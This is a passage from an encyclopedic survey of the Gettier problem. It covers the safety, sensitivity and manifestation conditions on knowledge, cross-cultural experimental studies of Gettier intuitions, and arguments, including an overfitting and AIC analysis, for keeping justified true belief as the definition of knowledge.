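Scepticism causes a similar problem. George can see his hands, and his belief that he has them is sensitive because he would not hold it if he had lost them. He also believes that no demon has taken his hands and deceived him about it, but this belief is not sensitive, because he would still hold it if a demon had. A sensitivity theorist must therefore say that George knows he has hands but doesn't know that he is not the handless victim of a demon. Keith DeRose called such combinations "abominable", and most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition.

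In 1999 Sosa proposed reversing the condition. A belief that P is safe if P is true in every nearby possible situation (one similar to the actual situation) in which the person believes it. If there are no demons and George has never been in danger of meeting one, his belief that no demon is deceiving him is safe, though it is not sensitive. Safety also fits the ordinary thought that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong.

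Turri argues that both conditions admit beliefs that are not knowledge. In a variant of the case of Shep and the disguised dog, the dog follows Shep around, shows itself only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps him away from anything else that might fool him. Shep could then hardly be wrong about whether a sheep is nearby, so his belief is safe. He would not believe it if there were none, so his belief is also sensitive. But he is still looking at a dog and taking it for a sheep, so it would be odd if he knew in this case and not in the original one.

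Juan Comesaña's Halloween party example suggests that safety also rules out some cases of knowledge. Judy gives every guest the same correct directions to the party, but the host has told her that if she sees Michael, the party will move to another house. One guest almost comes in a realistic Michael costume. He asks Judy the way and seems to learn it from her, yet his belief could easily have been false, because the party would have moved if he had worn the costume.

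A defender can say that the situation in which he wears the costume isn't near enough to matter. But then she needs a measure of nearness, and it is hard to see how she could get one except from our judgements about who knows. Williamson accepts this. He thinks knowledge requires safety, but that we may have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether her belief is safe. If so, safety may be a requirement for knowledge, but it can't help to define it.

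### Truth that manifests ability

Sosa later compared the believer to an archer. A shot can hit the target, it can be skilful, and it can hit the target *because* it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa identified knowledge with belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Smith reasons competently, but his belief about Barcelona is true because of where Brown happens to be.

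Turri thinks that "because" is too loose. In his example, Watson is competently examining a murder scene, and Sherlock Holmes sees that the evidence will mislead Watson into thinking that the murderer has a limp. Impressed by Watson's competence and not wanting him to be discouraged, Holmes slips out and kicks the murderer so hard that he limps for the rest of his life. Watson's belief is now true because he was competent, but he doesn't know that the murderer has a limp.

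Turri argues that Gettier cases lack a relation we already recognise outside epistemology. A microwave oven normally boils a cup of water by heating it with microwaves. Suppose instead that a badly insulated wire catches fire, the oven stops working, and the fire boils the water. In both cases the water boils after someone switches on an oven that has the power to boil it, but the boiling *manifests* that power only in the normal case. Turri proposes that a person knows that P if and only if her having a true belief that P manifests her cognitive competence, by which he means any reliable ability to get at the truth. Mary's eyesight leads her to believe that her husband is in the room, but her being right does not manifest her eyesight, just as the boiling caused by the fire does not manifest the oven's power. Hans miscounted his handouts by one, but he does know that he has enough, because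 his careful counting and reasoning explain his success in the right way.

This is a modest correction to the JTB account. Turri writes it as K = J⇨TB, where the arrow stands for manifestation. The formula assumes that a person's justification comes from her intellectual abilities. If it does, the JTB account had all the right parts and left out only how they must fit together. A drawback is that Turri doesn't define "manifests" and relies on people's ability to recognise manifestation when they see it.

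Fake barns are the most obvious threat. Henry's eyesight seems to work on the real barn exactly as it would anywhere else, so his true belief seems to manifest that ability. Turri prefers to accept that Henry knows. For readers who disagree, he offers a stricter version on which the *safety* of the belief must also manifest the person's ability. He compares this with overwhelming an opponent, which requires winning by a comfortable margin. But this version needs an account of what could easily have happened, so it faces the same difficulty about nearness.

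Hetherington (2012) objects that Turri has changed the subject. Gettier set a problem for people who think that knowledge can rest on fallible justification, but Turri requires that having a true belief manifest the believer's ability, which is impossible if the belief is false. Hetherington therefore regards the requirement as infallibilist. This objection seems too demanding, because the abilities themselves remain fallible on Turri's view, and Mary can use hers well and still be wrong. Only the successful exercise of an ability guarantees truth. If that guarantee disqualifies Turri's solution, it also disqualifies any other condition that escapes Zagzebski's recipe by guaranteeing truth.

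### Giving up analysis

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson concluded that the search for a definition of knowledge was a mistake. He argues that knowledge is not built from belief and other parts, and that philosophers should use it to explain other things instead. For example, he holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If that is right, and justification is explained as support from evidence, then defining knowledge in terms of justification is circular.

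Williamson's view allows that knowledge requires truth, belief and justification. He compares knowledge with the colour red. Everything red is coloured, but there may be nothing except redness itself that we could add to "coloured" to define "red". Likewise, truth and belief could be necessary for knowledge even if no further condition would complete a definition of it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no very straightforward argument for the view that knowledge can't be analysed. Some concepts must lack an analysis, or definitions would go on for ever, but that doesn't show that knowledge is one of them. Most of the support for the view comes from how much it can explain. The failure of the alternatives also makes it attractive, and the encyclopedia's 2026 revision still reports that no analysis has won wide acceptance.

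Turri's theory suggests that Zagzebski's argument and many of the counterexamples count against definitions that list conditions a person could meet independently of one another. They don't show that knowledge has no parts, because the parts might have to be related in a particular way. An oven can have the power to boil water, and the water in it can boil, without the oven boiling the water, but this doesn't show that boiling something can't be analyzed.

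Williamson could reply, as he did about safety, that we can't tell whether a true belief manifests an ability until we have decided whether the person knows. That reply is clearly wrong about ovens, and probably about Mary, since we can see that her husband's being across the room has nothing to do with her eyesight. It is more plausible about Henry, because people who disagree about whether he knows he is looking at a barn may well disagree in the same way about whether his being right manifests his ability to recognise one.

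## Who shares the verdict: surveys and experiments

Gettier expected his readers to agree that Smith doesn't know, and most of them did. But nearly all of them were philosophers, so their agreement is poor evidence of what anyone else would say. If only philosophers share the verdict, Gettier may have refuted an account of how philosophers use the word "know", but not an account of the ordinary concept. Since 2001, philosophers and psychologists have asked thousands of people about Gettier cases, most of whom have never studied philosophy.

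### The stolen Buick

An early experiment suggested that the verdict was a Western one. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey a story about a man called Bob. His friend Jill drove a Buick for years, so he believes that her car is American. He does not know that a thief recently stole the Buick and that she now has a Pontiac, another American make. The students had to say whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it.

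Of the 66 students with a Western background, 74% chose "only believes", as most philosophers would. Only 43% of the East Asian students and 39% of the South Asian students did. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that philosophers shouldn't treat verdicts as evidence about knowledge if they depend on something as arbitrary as ethnicity. Their paper started a long debate about what would follow from the difference. But each Asian group had only 23 members, and if two of the East Asian students had changed their answers, most of that group would have agreed with the philosophers.

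Later researchers could not find the difference again. Kim and Yuan, in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015), repeated the experiment in person with 202 students at Yale, using the same wording. Among the 82 East Asian students, 85% answered "only believes", as did 86% of the 58 white students. Assimilation into American culture does not seem to explain the East Asian students' answers, since 84% of those whose first language was not English said that Bob only believes it, compared with 87% of the rest.

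Kim and Yuan did not compare South Asian students with the others. Nagel, San Juan and Mar had made that comparison among Canadian undergraduates in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs* (2013), using the same story but different answer options. In their study, 57% of 42 South Asian students denied that Bob knew, as did 68% of 63 white students and 71% of 21 East Asian students. Across all six ethnic groups, the rate of denial ranged from 36% to 73%. The differences were not statistically significant, but some of the groups were very small. The results are good evidence against a gap as large as the one at Rutgers, but not strong evidence that all the groups agree.

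### Seventeen languages

All these participants answered in English, so the experiments did not show whether the words for "know" in other languages fit the JTB account better. Machery, Stich and colleagues tested this in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015) in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one of their stories, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary hasn't come home from work. He telephones a hospital and hears that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital, so Paul is right that she is in hospital.

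Participants answered two questions about what Paul knew. The plain question let them choose between "knows" and "doesn't know". The contrast question replaced "doesn't know" with "feels like he knows, but doesn't actually know", to identify people who say that Paul "knows" but only mean that he feels sure.

Participants also rated how justified the belief was. Anyone who thinks Paul's belief is unjustified can deny that he knows without disagreeing with the JTB account. Machery and colleagues therefore based their main analysis on the 245 people who rated the belief's justification above the midpoint in every story, but the results were similar when they included the other participants.

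Between 65% and 95% of participants denied knowledge on the contrast question, depending on the country and which of two Gettier stories they were judging. Only about a third of the Bengali speakers did so on the plain question. Machery and colleagues suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing, *jáná*, doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing, which would explain why the same people answered the two questions differently. A defender of the JTB account could reply that the plain question is the better guide to how Bengali speakers normally use the word, and that "actually know" leads them to apply a stricter standard.

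Machery, Stich and colleagues then tried Paul's story on a much larger scale in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (2017). Their final sample was 2,230 people at 24 sites, speaking 17 languages. At 23 of the sites, roughly 70% to 90% of participants denied knowledge on the contrast question. One of these sites was in Colombia, where the participants were Nasa, an indigenous people. The exception was a group of only 21 Bedouins in Israel.

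The plain question again produced less agreement. Most people in Britain, Brazil, China and South Korea said Paul didn't know, while most in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said he did. Machery and colleagues found no geographical or linguistic pattern in these answers. So everyday use of "know" and its translations may well vary by place, but most people nearly everywhere distinguish Paul's state from knowledge when a question draws their attention to the difference.

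### Watches, pens and coins

Starmans and Friedman (2012), in *The folk conception of knowledge*, concluded instead that most people think of knowledge as something close to justified true belief. They noticed that earlier experimenters had not compared Gettier cases with closely matched ordinary ones. A participant who denied that Bob knew might also have denied it if nobody had stolen the Buick.

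In their first experiment, Peter leaves his book and black plastic watch on a table and goes to shower. A burglar steals the watch and leaves an identical one in its place. Asked about the watch, 72% of participants said Peter "really knows" there is a watch on the table. Asked instead about the book, which the burglar hadn't touched, 88% said he knows it is there. In a version where the burglar left a dollar bill in place of the watch, only 11% said Peter knows there is a watch on the table.

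Starmans and Friedman concluded that the switch made little difference. But when they combined each answer with the participant's confidence in it, the watch scored lower than the book. The switch made people less willing to attribute knowledge, though not enough to change most people's answers.

Nagel and colleagues raise the possibility that participants in Gettier cases may be thinking of an earlier moment when the character did know. Peter certainly knew that his watch was there when he put it down, but this doesn't explain his case very well, because he also knew it at first in the version with the dollar bill. Having a single burglar both take the watch and replace it doesn't explain the result either. When one burglar took Katie's pen and a second absent-mindedly left an identical one, 69% of participants still said that Katie knew there was a pen on the table.

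Starmans and Friedman then found a kind of Gettier case in which most people do deny knowledge. Corey puts a coin in his piggy bank and believes that the bank contains a quarter from 1936. His roommate takes the coin out, but a 1936 quarter was already inside. In one version, Corey's coin really was from 1936, and in the other it was a damaged 1938 coin that looked as if it was from 1936. Across this and a similar story about yogurt, 67% of participants attributed knowledge in the first version but only 30% did in the second. Starmans and Friedman call the evidence "authentic" in the first version and "apparent" in the second.

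This result supports the JTB account less than they suggest. When Corey misreads the damaged coin, his belief is still justified and true, but most people say he doesn't know, which is a counterexample to the account. Gettier's cases are also of this kind, because Smith relies on a false promise about Jones's job and on misleading signs that Jones owns a Ford. Starmans and Friedman acknowledge that people may require authentic evidence as a fourth condition. If so, the ordinary concept is not justified true belief, though it may allow some luck that philosophers exclude.

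In experiments published in 2015, Derek Powell and his colleagues had people read that a character "thought" something. Without asking about knowledge, they later counted how often the readers misremembered the word as "knew". This mistake was common when someone had deliberately replaced an object with another of the same kind, but not when the character had been fooled by a counterfeit. The result fits the difference between Peter's watch and Corey's damaged coin. It also makes it less likely that the difference comes only from how experimenters phrase their questions, though misremembering a word is indirect evidence of what a reader thinks a character knows.

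### How the question affects the answer

The wording of the answer options has a large effect on how many people attribute knowledge. When Western students at Rutgers read the story about the Buick and chose between "really knows" and "only believes", 26% attributed knowledge. Starmans and Friedman report that 42% of Simon Cullen's North American participants did so when he repeated the story with the options "knows" and "does not know".

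Nagel and colleagues asked a second question to try to find out what people meant when they said that someone knew something. Their 208 students read stories including ordinary true beliefs, false beliefs, Gettier cases and what epistemologists call sceptical pressure cases, in which nothing goes wrong but the story mentions that something could have. For example, a woman reads the time from a working clock, but students also read that clocks sometimes break and that she hasn't checked this one. Students who said that a character knew then had to choose whether she did know or only felt as if she knew.

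| Kind of story | Said at first that the character knew | Still said so after the second question | Average justification rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true belief | 86% | 75% | 6.45 |
| Sceptical pressure | 67% | 41% | 5.97 |
| Gettier case | 59% | 35% | 6.08 |
| False belief | 32% | 14% | 5.65 |

Nagel and colleagues concluded that people outside philosophy share the philosophers' verdict. Starmans and Friedman objected that the second question gave only those who had attributed knowledge a chance to change their minds, which made denials more likely. The objection matters because participants attributed knowledge in most of their first answers about Gettier cases.

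Still, pressure from the second question doesn't fully explain why people changed their answers. Of those who had attributed knowledge, 40% took it back in the Gettier cases, compared with only 12% in the ordinary stories. Even in their first answers, people attributed knowledge less often when a case had a Gettier structure. This drop, called the Gettier effect, was 27 percentage points.

The sceptical pressure cases are more awkward for Nagel and colleagues. The clock works and the woman reads it correctly, but attributions of knowledge fell almost as far as in the Gettier cases. They suggest the same explanation for both. A reader thinking about broken clocks would want to check this one, and judges the woman as though she should have the same worry. If they are right, some of the Gettier effect comes from reminding people about error and would appear even without luck. A defender of the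 JTB account can then ask why denials of knowledge in Gettier cases should count against the account if denials in sceptical pressure cases don't.

Nagel and colleagues also found that people were at first more willing to attribute knowledge when the evidence was authentic than when it was only apparent. The two teams disagree about whether people usually deny knowledge in the authentic cases, and the answer depends heavily on whether one counts people's first reply or their second.

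Recent work gives some support to asking a second question. Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues report a further result of the experiment on climate change and astrophysics in *Justified True Belief revisited*: more than half the participants attributed knowledge of a *false* claim to someone who was confident of it. If people often use "knows" to mean "is sure", asking only whether someone knows will overstate how many of them disagree with Gettier. Fischer and colleagues also complain that Gettier cases are a poor guide to everyday judgements, because they always combine strong justification with an unusual coincidence. That is a good reason not to treat these experiments as a complete description of the ordinary concept, but they still matter because the JTB account is meant to hold in unusual cases too.

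### Fake barns and threats that fail

People outside philosophy seem more willing to say that Henry, who sees the one real barn in a district full of facades, knows it is a barn. David Colaço and his colleagues reported in 2014 that people were less willing to attribute knowledge in fake-barn cases than in ordinary ones, but on the whole still attributed it. Increasing the number of fakes made no difference. Older participants were less willing to attribute knowledge than younger ones, but Machery and colleagues note that nobody has replicated this age effect.

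This result differs from the one for Paul's story and gives some support to philosophers who think that Henry knows. It also makes fake barns a poor example for anyone who wants to use public opinion against the JTB account.

John Turri, Wesley Buckwalter and Peter Blouw offered a more general explanation in *Knowledge and Luck* (2015). They found that luck greatly affects whether people attribute knowledge when it changes the explanation of why a belief is true, and has much less effect when it only threatens to make the belief false. Luck changes the explanation of why Smith's belief about the coins is true, whereas the facades only threaten to make Henry's belief false.

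They also found that people were more willing to attribute knowledge when the fact that ended up making the belief true resembled the original one. That could explain why so many people said that Peter knew, since the burglar left him an identical watch. Paul's wife, by contrast, is in a different hospital for a different reason. Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, though, because Jill replaced one American car with another and about 86% of the students at Yale still denied that Bob knew.

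In one experiment, Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw found no reliable difference between a case with a failed threat and an ordinary case of knowledge. In that case, an ecologist correctly identifies a squirrel in a park that similar-looking animals have begun to invade. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (*Registered Replication Report*, 2024) tested this story and two others on 4,724 people in 19 regions of the world. Their participants, however, were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in the ordinary cases as in the Gettier cases.

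The squirrel story produced the smallest effect of the three, about the same size as in the original experiment. So the first team may have been right that a failed threat has a small effect, and may have had too few participants to detect it. Hall and colleagues suggest that the differences between stories may also reflect factors unrelated to knowledge, such as what the main character is like. Fischer and colleagues cite an earlier example, in which people more often described women than men as "knowing by luck", even when they thought that both knew to the same extent.

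### The hospital and the clock

Machery and his collaborators did not think agreement across cultures was enough to make the verdict trustworthy. *Gettier Was Framed!* (Machery, Stich and colleagues 2018) compared Paul's story with one based on Russell's clock. Wanda looks at a station clock that shows 4:15 and concludes that this is the time. The clock has been stuck there for two days, but by coincidence it is right. In one experiment, 298 Americans read one of these stories either before or after a story about a justified but false belief, in which Emma takes a fake diamond for a real one.

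| Story or position | Denied knowledge on the plain question | Denied knowledge on the contrast question |
|---|---|---|
| Paul and the hospital | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| Wanda and the clock | 35.3% | 63.3% |
| Either story, read before Emma's | 61.5% | 79.1% |
| Either story, read after Emma's | 49.7% | 69.0% |

The choice of story made a much larger difference than the order. On the plain question, nearly two-thirds of people said Wanda knew what time it was. The difference between the stories appeared again in another experiment with 303 people, though it was smaller on the contrast question, at about 11 percentage points.

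Reading Emma's story first reduced denials by 10 to 12 points. Reading about an ordinary case of knowledge first had no such effect, so reading another story wasn't enough to cause the reduction. Machery and colleagues suggest that people compare each case with a typical example of knowledge, and that after judging that Emma doesn't know because her belief is false, they give more weight to truth. Wanda's or Paul's true belief then looks more like knowledge to them.

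This guess is plausible, but they had not tested it. Defenders of philosophical method have explained order effects in general more favourably, suggesting that people learn something from the first case and apply it to the second. Machery and colleagues reply that nothing in Emma's story would make it reasonable to judge Paul or Wanda differently.

They also argue that Paul's and Wanda's stories differ only in details irrelevant to knowledge, such as whether the belief comes from testimony or from sight. But it may matter that Paul infers his true conclusion from the false belief that his wife is in University Hospital, while Wanda simply reads the clock and takes for granted that it is working. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such unstated assumptions count as false premises. Participants may therefore be responding, at least in part, to a feature that some theories of knowledge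 treat as important. That would make their answers look less arbitrary, but they would still disagree with most philosophers, who say that neither Paul nor Wanda knows.

### Philosophers and everyone else

In a study published in 2020, Starmans and Friedman gave Gettier cases and ordinary cases to philosophers, more than 1,500 academics in seven other disciplines, and people outside universities. The other academics judged much as the general public did, and both groups attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers denied it. So the difference doesn't come from being highly educated or doing research for a living.

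Mentioning a possible error made the other groups much less willing to attribute knowledge, but it didn't affect the philosophers, who were less sceptical overall. This partly answers the worry about sceptical pressure cases. When philosophers deny that Smith knows, it probably isn't just because Gettier's story made them think about mistakes.

Philosophers might be better judges of such cases. In *Putting Gettier to the test*, Turri describes the suggestion that training helps philosophers notice small but important details. He also mentions the possibility that other people answer with practical concerns in mind rather than report their judgement of the case itself. If other people are overlooking details, a clearer presentation should help them. Machery and colleagues report that when Turri presented a Gettier case in stages to 27 people in India, 85% denied that its protagonist had knowledge.

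The experiment at 24 sites provides some further support. People who did well on a short test of whether they check their first thoughts were more likely to deny that Paul knew. The odds of denial were two to three times as high for people with a perfect score as for those who got every question wrong. But another study, which included a clock story, found no such effect. Nagel and colleagues also found no significant difference between students who had taken philosophy and those who hadn't, though most who had taken it had taken only one course.

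Philosophers may also agree because they learned the same examples from the same teachers, or because students who disagree are less likely to stay in the subject. These experiments can't rule out either explanation, because comparing philosophers with other people shows that their judgements differ, but not why they differ or which group is right. To find out why, researchers would need to follow the same people from before they began studying philosophy until well afterwards.

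### Whether the verdict can still refute the account

Machery and colleagues conclude that we should suspend judgement about whether people in Gettier cases have knowledge. Most people who read Paul's story on its own say that he doesn't know, but most who read Wanda's after Emma's say, when asked the plain question, that she does. Machery and colleagues argue that we should trust neither judgement, since there seems to be no good reason to trust one over the other. They add that personality also affects the verdict. They estimate that if 80% of the least conscientious people denied that Paul knew, only about 60% of the most conscientious would, and it is hard to see why either group should be the better judge.

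Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, accept that judgements about cases are fallible, but argue that Gettier cases need not have the "disturbing characteristics" that Machery thinks make philosophical cases unreliable. The experiments give this some support. Paul's story is unusual, but it is short and easy to follow, and large majorities gave the same verdict on the contrast question at almost every site.

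Machery's argument also depends on grouping together cases that people judge differently. Since one counterexample is enough, a critic of the JTB account can give up Peter's watch, Henry's barn and even Wanda's clock, and rely on Paul's story or Corey's damaged coin. The order effect is too small to reverse the verdict on Paul, and men and women did not differ in the sample of more than 2,000. The critic's evidence is weakest on the plain question, where people in several countries say that Paul knows. To explain those answers away, she has to assume that some participants use "knows" loosely, which the experiments make likely but do not prove.

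The majority could be wrong about Paul or right about Wanda. The surveys are evidence about the ordinary concept of knowledge, and they support Gettier more clearly in cases like his own than in many that philosophers have invented since. They don't settle how much weight such verdicts should have when they conflict with a theory's other advantages, such as simplicity. Weinberg's *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* addresses that question.

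## The case for keeping the account as the true theory

A defender who keeps the JTB account as a strict definition, and agrees that Smith's beliefs are justified and true, has to say that Smith knows. Turri states the argument against the account in two premises. The first is that if the account is true, people in Gettier cases know, and the second is that they don't. The account itself implies the first premise, so the defender has to reject the second. McGinn agrees that Smith doesn't know but denies that a true theory of knowledge must cover every conceivable case, a reply that a defender of the strict definition can't give.

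Few such defenders deny that Smith seems not to know, but they argue that the appearance is misleading. Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, compares the situation with an old objection to Copernicus. If the earth moves round the sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could see a shift, so his opponents concluded that he was wrong. But they had also wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the shift to be visible to the naked eye. Mizrahi thinks a Gettier case likewise shows only that either the JTB account is false or our judgements about imaginary cases are a poor guide to knowledge.

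The comparison isn't exact, because if Smith doesn't know, the account is false, however we found out. The reliability of our judgements affects only whether we should accept that he doesn't know. A defender also can't dismiss all such judgements, because, as *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* points out, she would then have little evidence for the JTB account either. She needs a reason to distrust this judgement in particular.

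### Weatherson's four tests

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, observes that philosophers treat counterexamples differently in different subjects. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person would be right if it had the best results overall. Nearly everyone finds this wrong, but moral philosophers usually count it as a cost of the theory, not as an immediate refutation. In the theory of knowledge, one story is usually enough. Weatherson thinks that moral philosophers have the better method, and he proposes four tests for an analysis:

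1. It should have few counterexamples. A counterexample does less damage if the judgement behind it is weak, if the case is fantastic, or if we can explain why people would misjudge it.
2. It should not have unacceptable theoretical consequences.
3. It should define a theoretically significant concept in terms of other significant concepts.
4. It should be simple.

His example for the second test is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually make decisions. A definition of a *good* decision based on this theory would agree with many of our judgements. But it would make the best choice depend on how someone described the options, which is unacceptable however many judgements it matches.

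Another example shows how to defend a theory against a counterexample. Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act such as scratching one's head was neither voluntary nor involuntary, because it sounds odd to call it either. Paul Grice thought the act was voluntary, and that saying so sounds odd because people normally ask whether an act was voluntary only when something about it is suspect. He could therefore keep a simpler theory of voluntary action and explain the oddity with ideas about conversation that he needed anyway.

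Weatherson concedes that the JTB account does badly on the first test. But he thinks it seems to do better than its rivals on the other three, and that this may be enough to make it correct. He calls this possible, "although perhaps not likely". One reason for caution is that Weatherson, unlike Grice with head-scratching, doesn't explain why nearly everyone would get Smith's case wrong.

### Whales and the meaning of "knows"

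An obvious objection is that words mean what people use them to mean. If competent speakers refuse to say that Smith "knows", a philosopher who says it seems to be giving the word a new meaning. Weatherson replies that people once called whales fish. If use settled meaning completely, they would have been right, because their word "fish" would have covered whales. He thinks they were wrong. They could have discovered the mistake without learning anything new about whales, by learning more about the great majority of fish and finding that living in water was not the most important thing those animals had in common.

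Weatherson takes his theory of meaning from the American philosopher David Lewis, who held that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, while an unnatural property groups things arbitrarily. Weatherson's carpet and the Battle of Agincourt share the property of belonging to the set that contains just those two things, but that doesn't make them alike. On this theory, a word refers to the property with the best overall combination of naturalness and fit with how people use the word. A word can therefore mean a very natural property even if people misapply the word in some cases, though not if they misapply it in most.

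Perhaps no reasonably natural property fits all our verdicts about knowledge. Weatherson takes the long failure to find a fourth condition as a sign of this. Justified true belief might be the nearest natural property, since it combines a few simple and important features. "Knows" would then refer to it, and Smith would know in Gettier's cases, even if we are inclined to deny it. A speaker who began to say that Smith knows would be correcting a mistake without changing the word's meaning.

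Weatherson also thinks "knows" is unlikely to refer to something quite unnatural, in the way that "blue" refers to a rather arbitrary stretch of the spectrum. His reason is that when two people disagree about whether someone knows something, we normally assume that at least one of them is mistaken. We are much more willing to say that a disagreement about whether a patch is blue is only about words.

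He also uses an argument from the philosopher William Ramsey against the idea that knowledge depends on resemblance to typical examples. If it did, then for any proposed condition we could easily find cases of knowledge that fail it, just as Wittgenstein found games that didn't fit proposed definitions of a game. But since Gettier, nearly all the counterexamples have been cases that meet the proposed conditions but are not knowledge. Radford's quiz and the rounded measurements are exceptions, though they have convinced far fewer philosophers.

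Weinberg doubts that anyone could apply the test of naturalness. It is hard to say whether justified true belief is more natural than true belief from a reliable source, or what investigation would settle the question. He and Stephen Crowley have also suggested that the most natural property in the area may be knowledge itself, with no definition in other terms.

Weatherson argued that knowledge can't be a basic feature of the world like electric charge. If someone knows something, she knows it because of other facts about her and her situation. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that those other facts are justification, truth and belief. Weatherson also allows that knowledge might be natural because, as Williamson holds, it is the most general state of mind a person can have only towards truths. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained would both be forms of knowledge.

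### Two ways of having a justified true belief

Peter Klein, one of the philosophers who proposed that knowledge requires a justification that no truth defeats, objected to Weatherson in conversation that a belief can be both justified and true in two very different ways. When a woman looks out of the window and sees rain, her belief that it is raining is in some sense justified *because* it is true. When Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, his belief's justification has nothing to do with its truth. Each kind of belief may form a natural group, but there is no good reason to combine the two. If Klein is right, "justified true belief" is like the old use of "fish", which grouped whales with trout because both live in water, and it lacks the naturalness that was meant to outweigh Smith's case.

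Weatherson finds this compelling at first sight, and says philosophers ought to use counterexamples this way. He also notes the surprising consequence that, if Klein is right, a combination of natural properties need not be natural. Justified belief and true belief both seem natural, and on two of Lewis's three explanations of naturalness, their combination should be natural too. But the consequence isn't very hard to accept, because being made of copper and being spherical are both real similarities, yet scientists don't need a special category for copper spheres.

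Williamson (2023) gives a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. He considers simple formal models of what a person believes. Let T be any true proposition, and B any proposition the person justifiably believes, true or false.

1. "T or B" is true, because T is true.
2. She justifiably believes "T or B", because it follows from B.
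3. So on the JTB account, she knows "T or B".

Conversely, every justified true belief P has this form, since P is equivalent to "P or P". In these models, the propositions that a person knows according to the JTB account are therefore exactly the disjunctions of a truth with something she justifiably believes. In Smith's belief about Barcelona, a typical example, T is "Brown is in Barcelona" and B is "Jones owns a Ford". Ordinary knowledge is the special case in which T and B are the same proposition. Williamson concludes that the JTB account makes knowledge an artificial category, which "know" is unlikely to mean.

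The models assume that people believe everything of the form "T or B" that follows from their justified beliefs. Real people don't, and few would ever form a belief like Gettier's "Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona". Williamson grants that the assumption may be unrealistic, but he doubts that an analysis that gives such awkward results in a simple model will do better in a complicated one. His result and Klein's objection damage Weatherson's position more than another Gettier case would, because Weatherson can accept any number of those cases as long as justified true belief is natural enough to make up for them.

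Turri has a different objection. He takes Weatherson to value systematic theories, which show how knowledge is related to other important concepts. Klein's theory adds a fourth condition to the JTB account, so it shows every relation the account shows, and one more. It is a little less simple, but it gives the usual verdict on Gettier cases. Turri concludes that Klein's theory is better by Weatherson's own standards.

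This argument is too quick, because if every extra concept made a theory more systematic, the longest list of conditions would always do best on that measure. It is also doubtful that Klein's theory fits our verdicts better overall. In its simple form it rules out much ordinary knowledge, as the case of the insane dean showed, and the repairs make it much less simple. Turri's own theory, that a true belief must manifest the person's ability, is a more serious rival, because it excludes the coincidences that Klein complained of.

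### More noise, simpler curves

Weinberg's argument doesn't rely on Lewis's theory of meaning. He accepts that people are fairly good at telling whether someone knows something, and asks what follows from the mistakes they do make. Scientists have the same problem with imperfect measurements. As Williamson explains, for any *n* points on an ordinary graph, each at a different horizontal position, there is a polynomial equation of degree *n* – 1 whose curve passes through all of them. But some of the points are wrong, and the curve passes through those too. It will probably swing wildly between the points and predict the next measurement badly, which scientists call overfitting. They often do better with a straight line that misses most of the points slightly.

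The economist Robin Hanson had applied this idea to ethics, arguing that we should prefer simpler principles the larger we expect the errors in our moral judgements to be. Weinberg applies it to knowledge and sums it up as "more noise means simpler curves". Verdicts on cases are the measurements, and theories of knowledge are the curves. Experiments have found that verdicts change with factors such as the order in which people read the cases, so a philosopher who adds conditions to a theory until it fits every verdict may be fitting it to errors.

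Weinberg thinks verdicts on Gettier cases are especially noisy, and suggests this is because we have had little practice with the kind of judgement they require. When we judge in daily life whether a person knows something, we usually consider whether she has an opinion about it and how far we trust her. We hardly ever know how she reached her belief, or that something she hasn't thought of might make it true. The verdict on a Gettier case depends on facts like these.

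Jennifer Nagel drew the opposite conclusion in a conversation with Weinberg. If people almost never meet Gettier cases but respond to them anyway, she suggested, they may have an inborn sensitivity to them. Weinberg answers that the sensitivity may be a general one, not part of how we judge knowledge. Turri's oven example suggests that it is general, since we notice the same pattern when a fire boils the water. But an ability can be general without being a source of error, as when we use our general grasp of cause and effect to judge who broke a window.

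Weinberg says that philosophers should take seriously the possibility that knowledge is justified true belief, but he doesn't conclude that it is. He says they can't yet tell whether the account's simplicity makes up for its poorer fit.

### A toy calculation

Statisticians have formulas for this kind of trade-off, and Weinberg mentions the Akaike information criterion as one that philosophers might learn to use. It gives each model a score:

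AIC = 2*k* – 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *L* is its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the actual data when its parameters are set to their best-fitting values. A lower score is better. An extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so it is worth including only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1.

Suppose that people's verdicts are wrong at a fixed rate *e*, which is less than a half, and that each error is independent of the others. If a theory is true, each verdict has a probability of 1 – *e* of agreeing with it and *e* of disagreeing. For *n* verdicts, of which *m* disagree with the theory,

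*L* = (1 – *e*)^(*n* – *m*) × *e*^*m*

Now suppose that a philosopher adds a fourth condition that brings the theory into line with one more verdict. This replaces one factor of *e* by 1 – *e*, which raises ln *L* by ln((1 – *e*)/*e*). If the condition costs *k* extra parameters, it improves the score only if the number of verdicts it rescues is greater than

*k* / ln((1 – *e*)/*e*)

If a condition adds three parameters, this threshold is about 1.4 when 10% of verdicts are wrong, so the condition has to make the theory fit at least two more verdicts. When 45% are wrong, the threshold rises to about 14.95, which means at least fifteen more.

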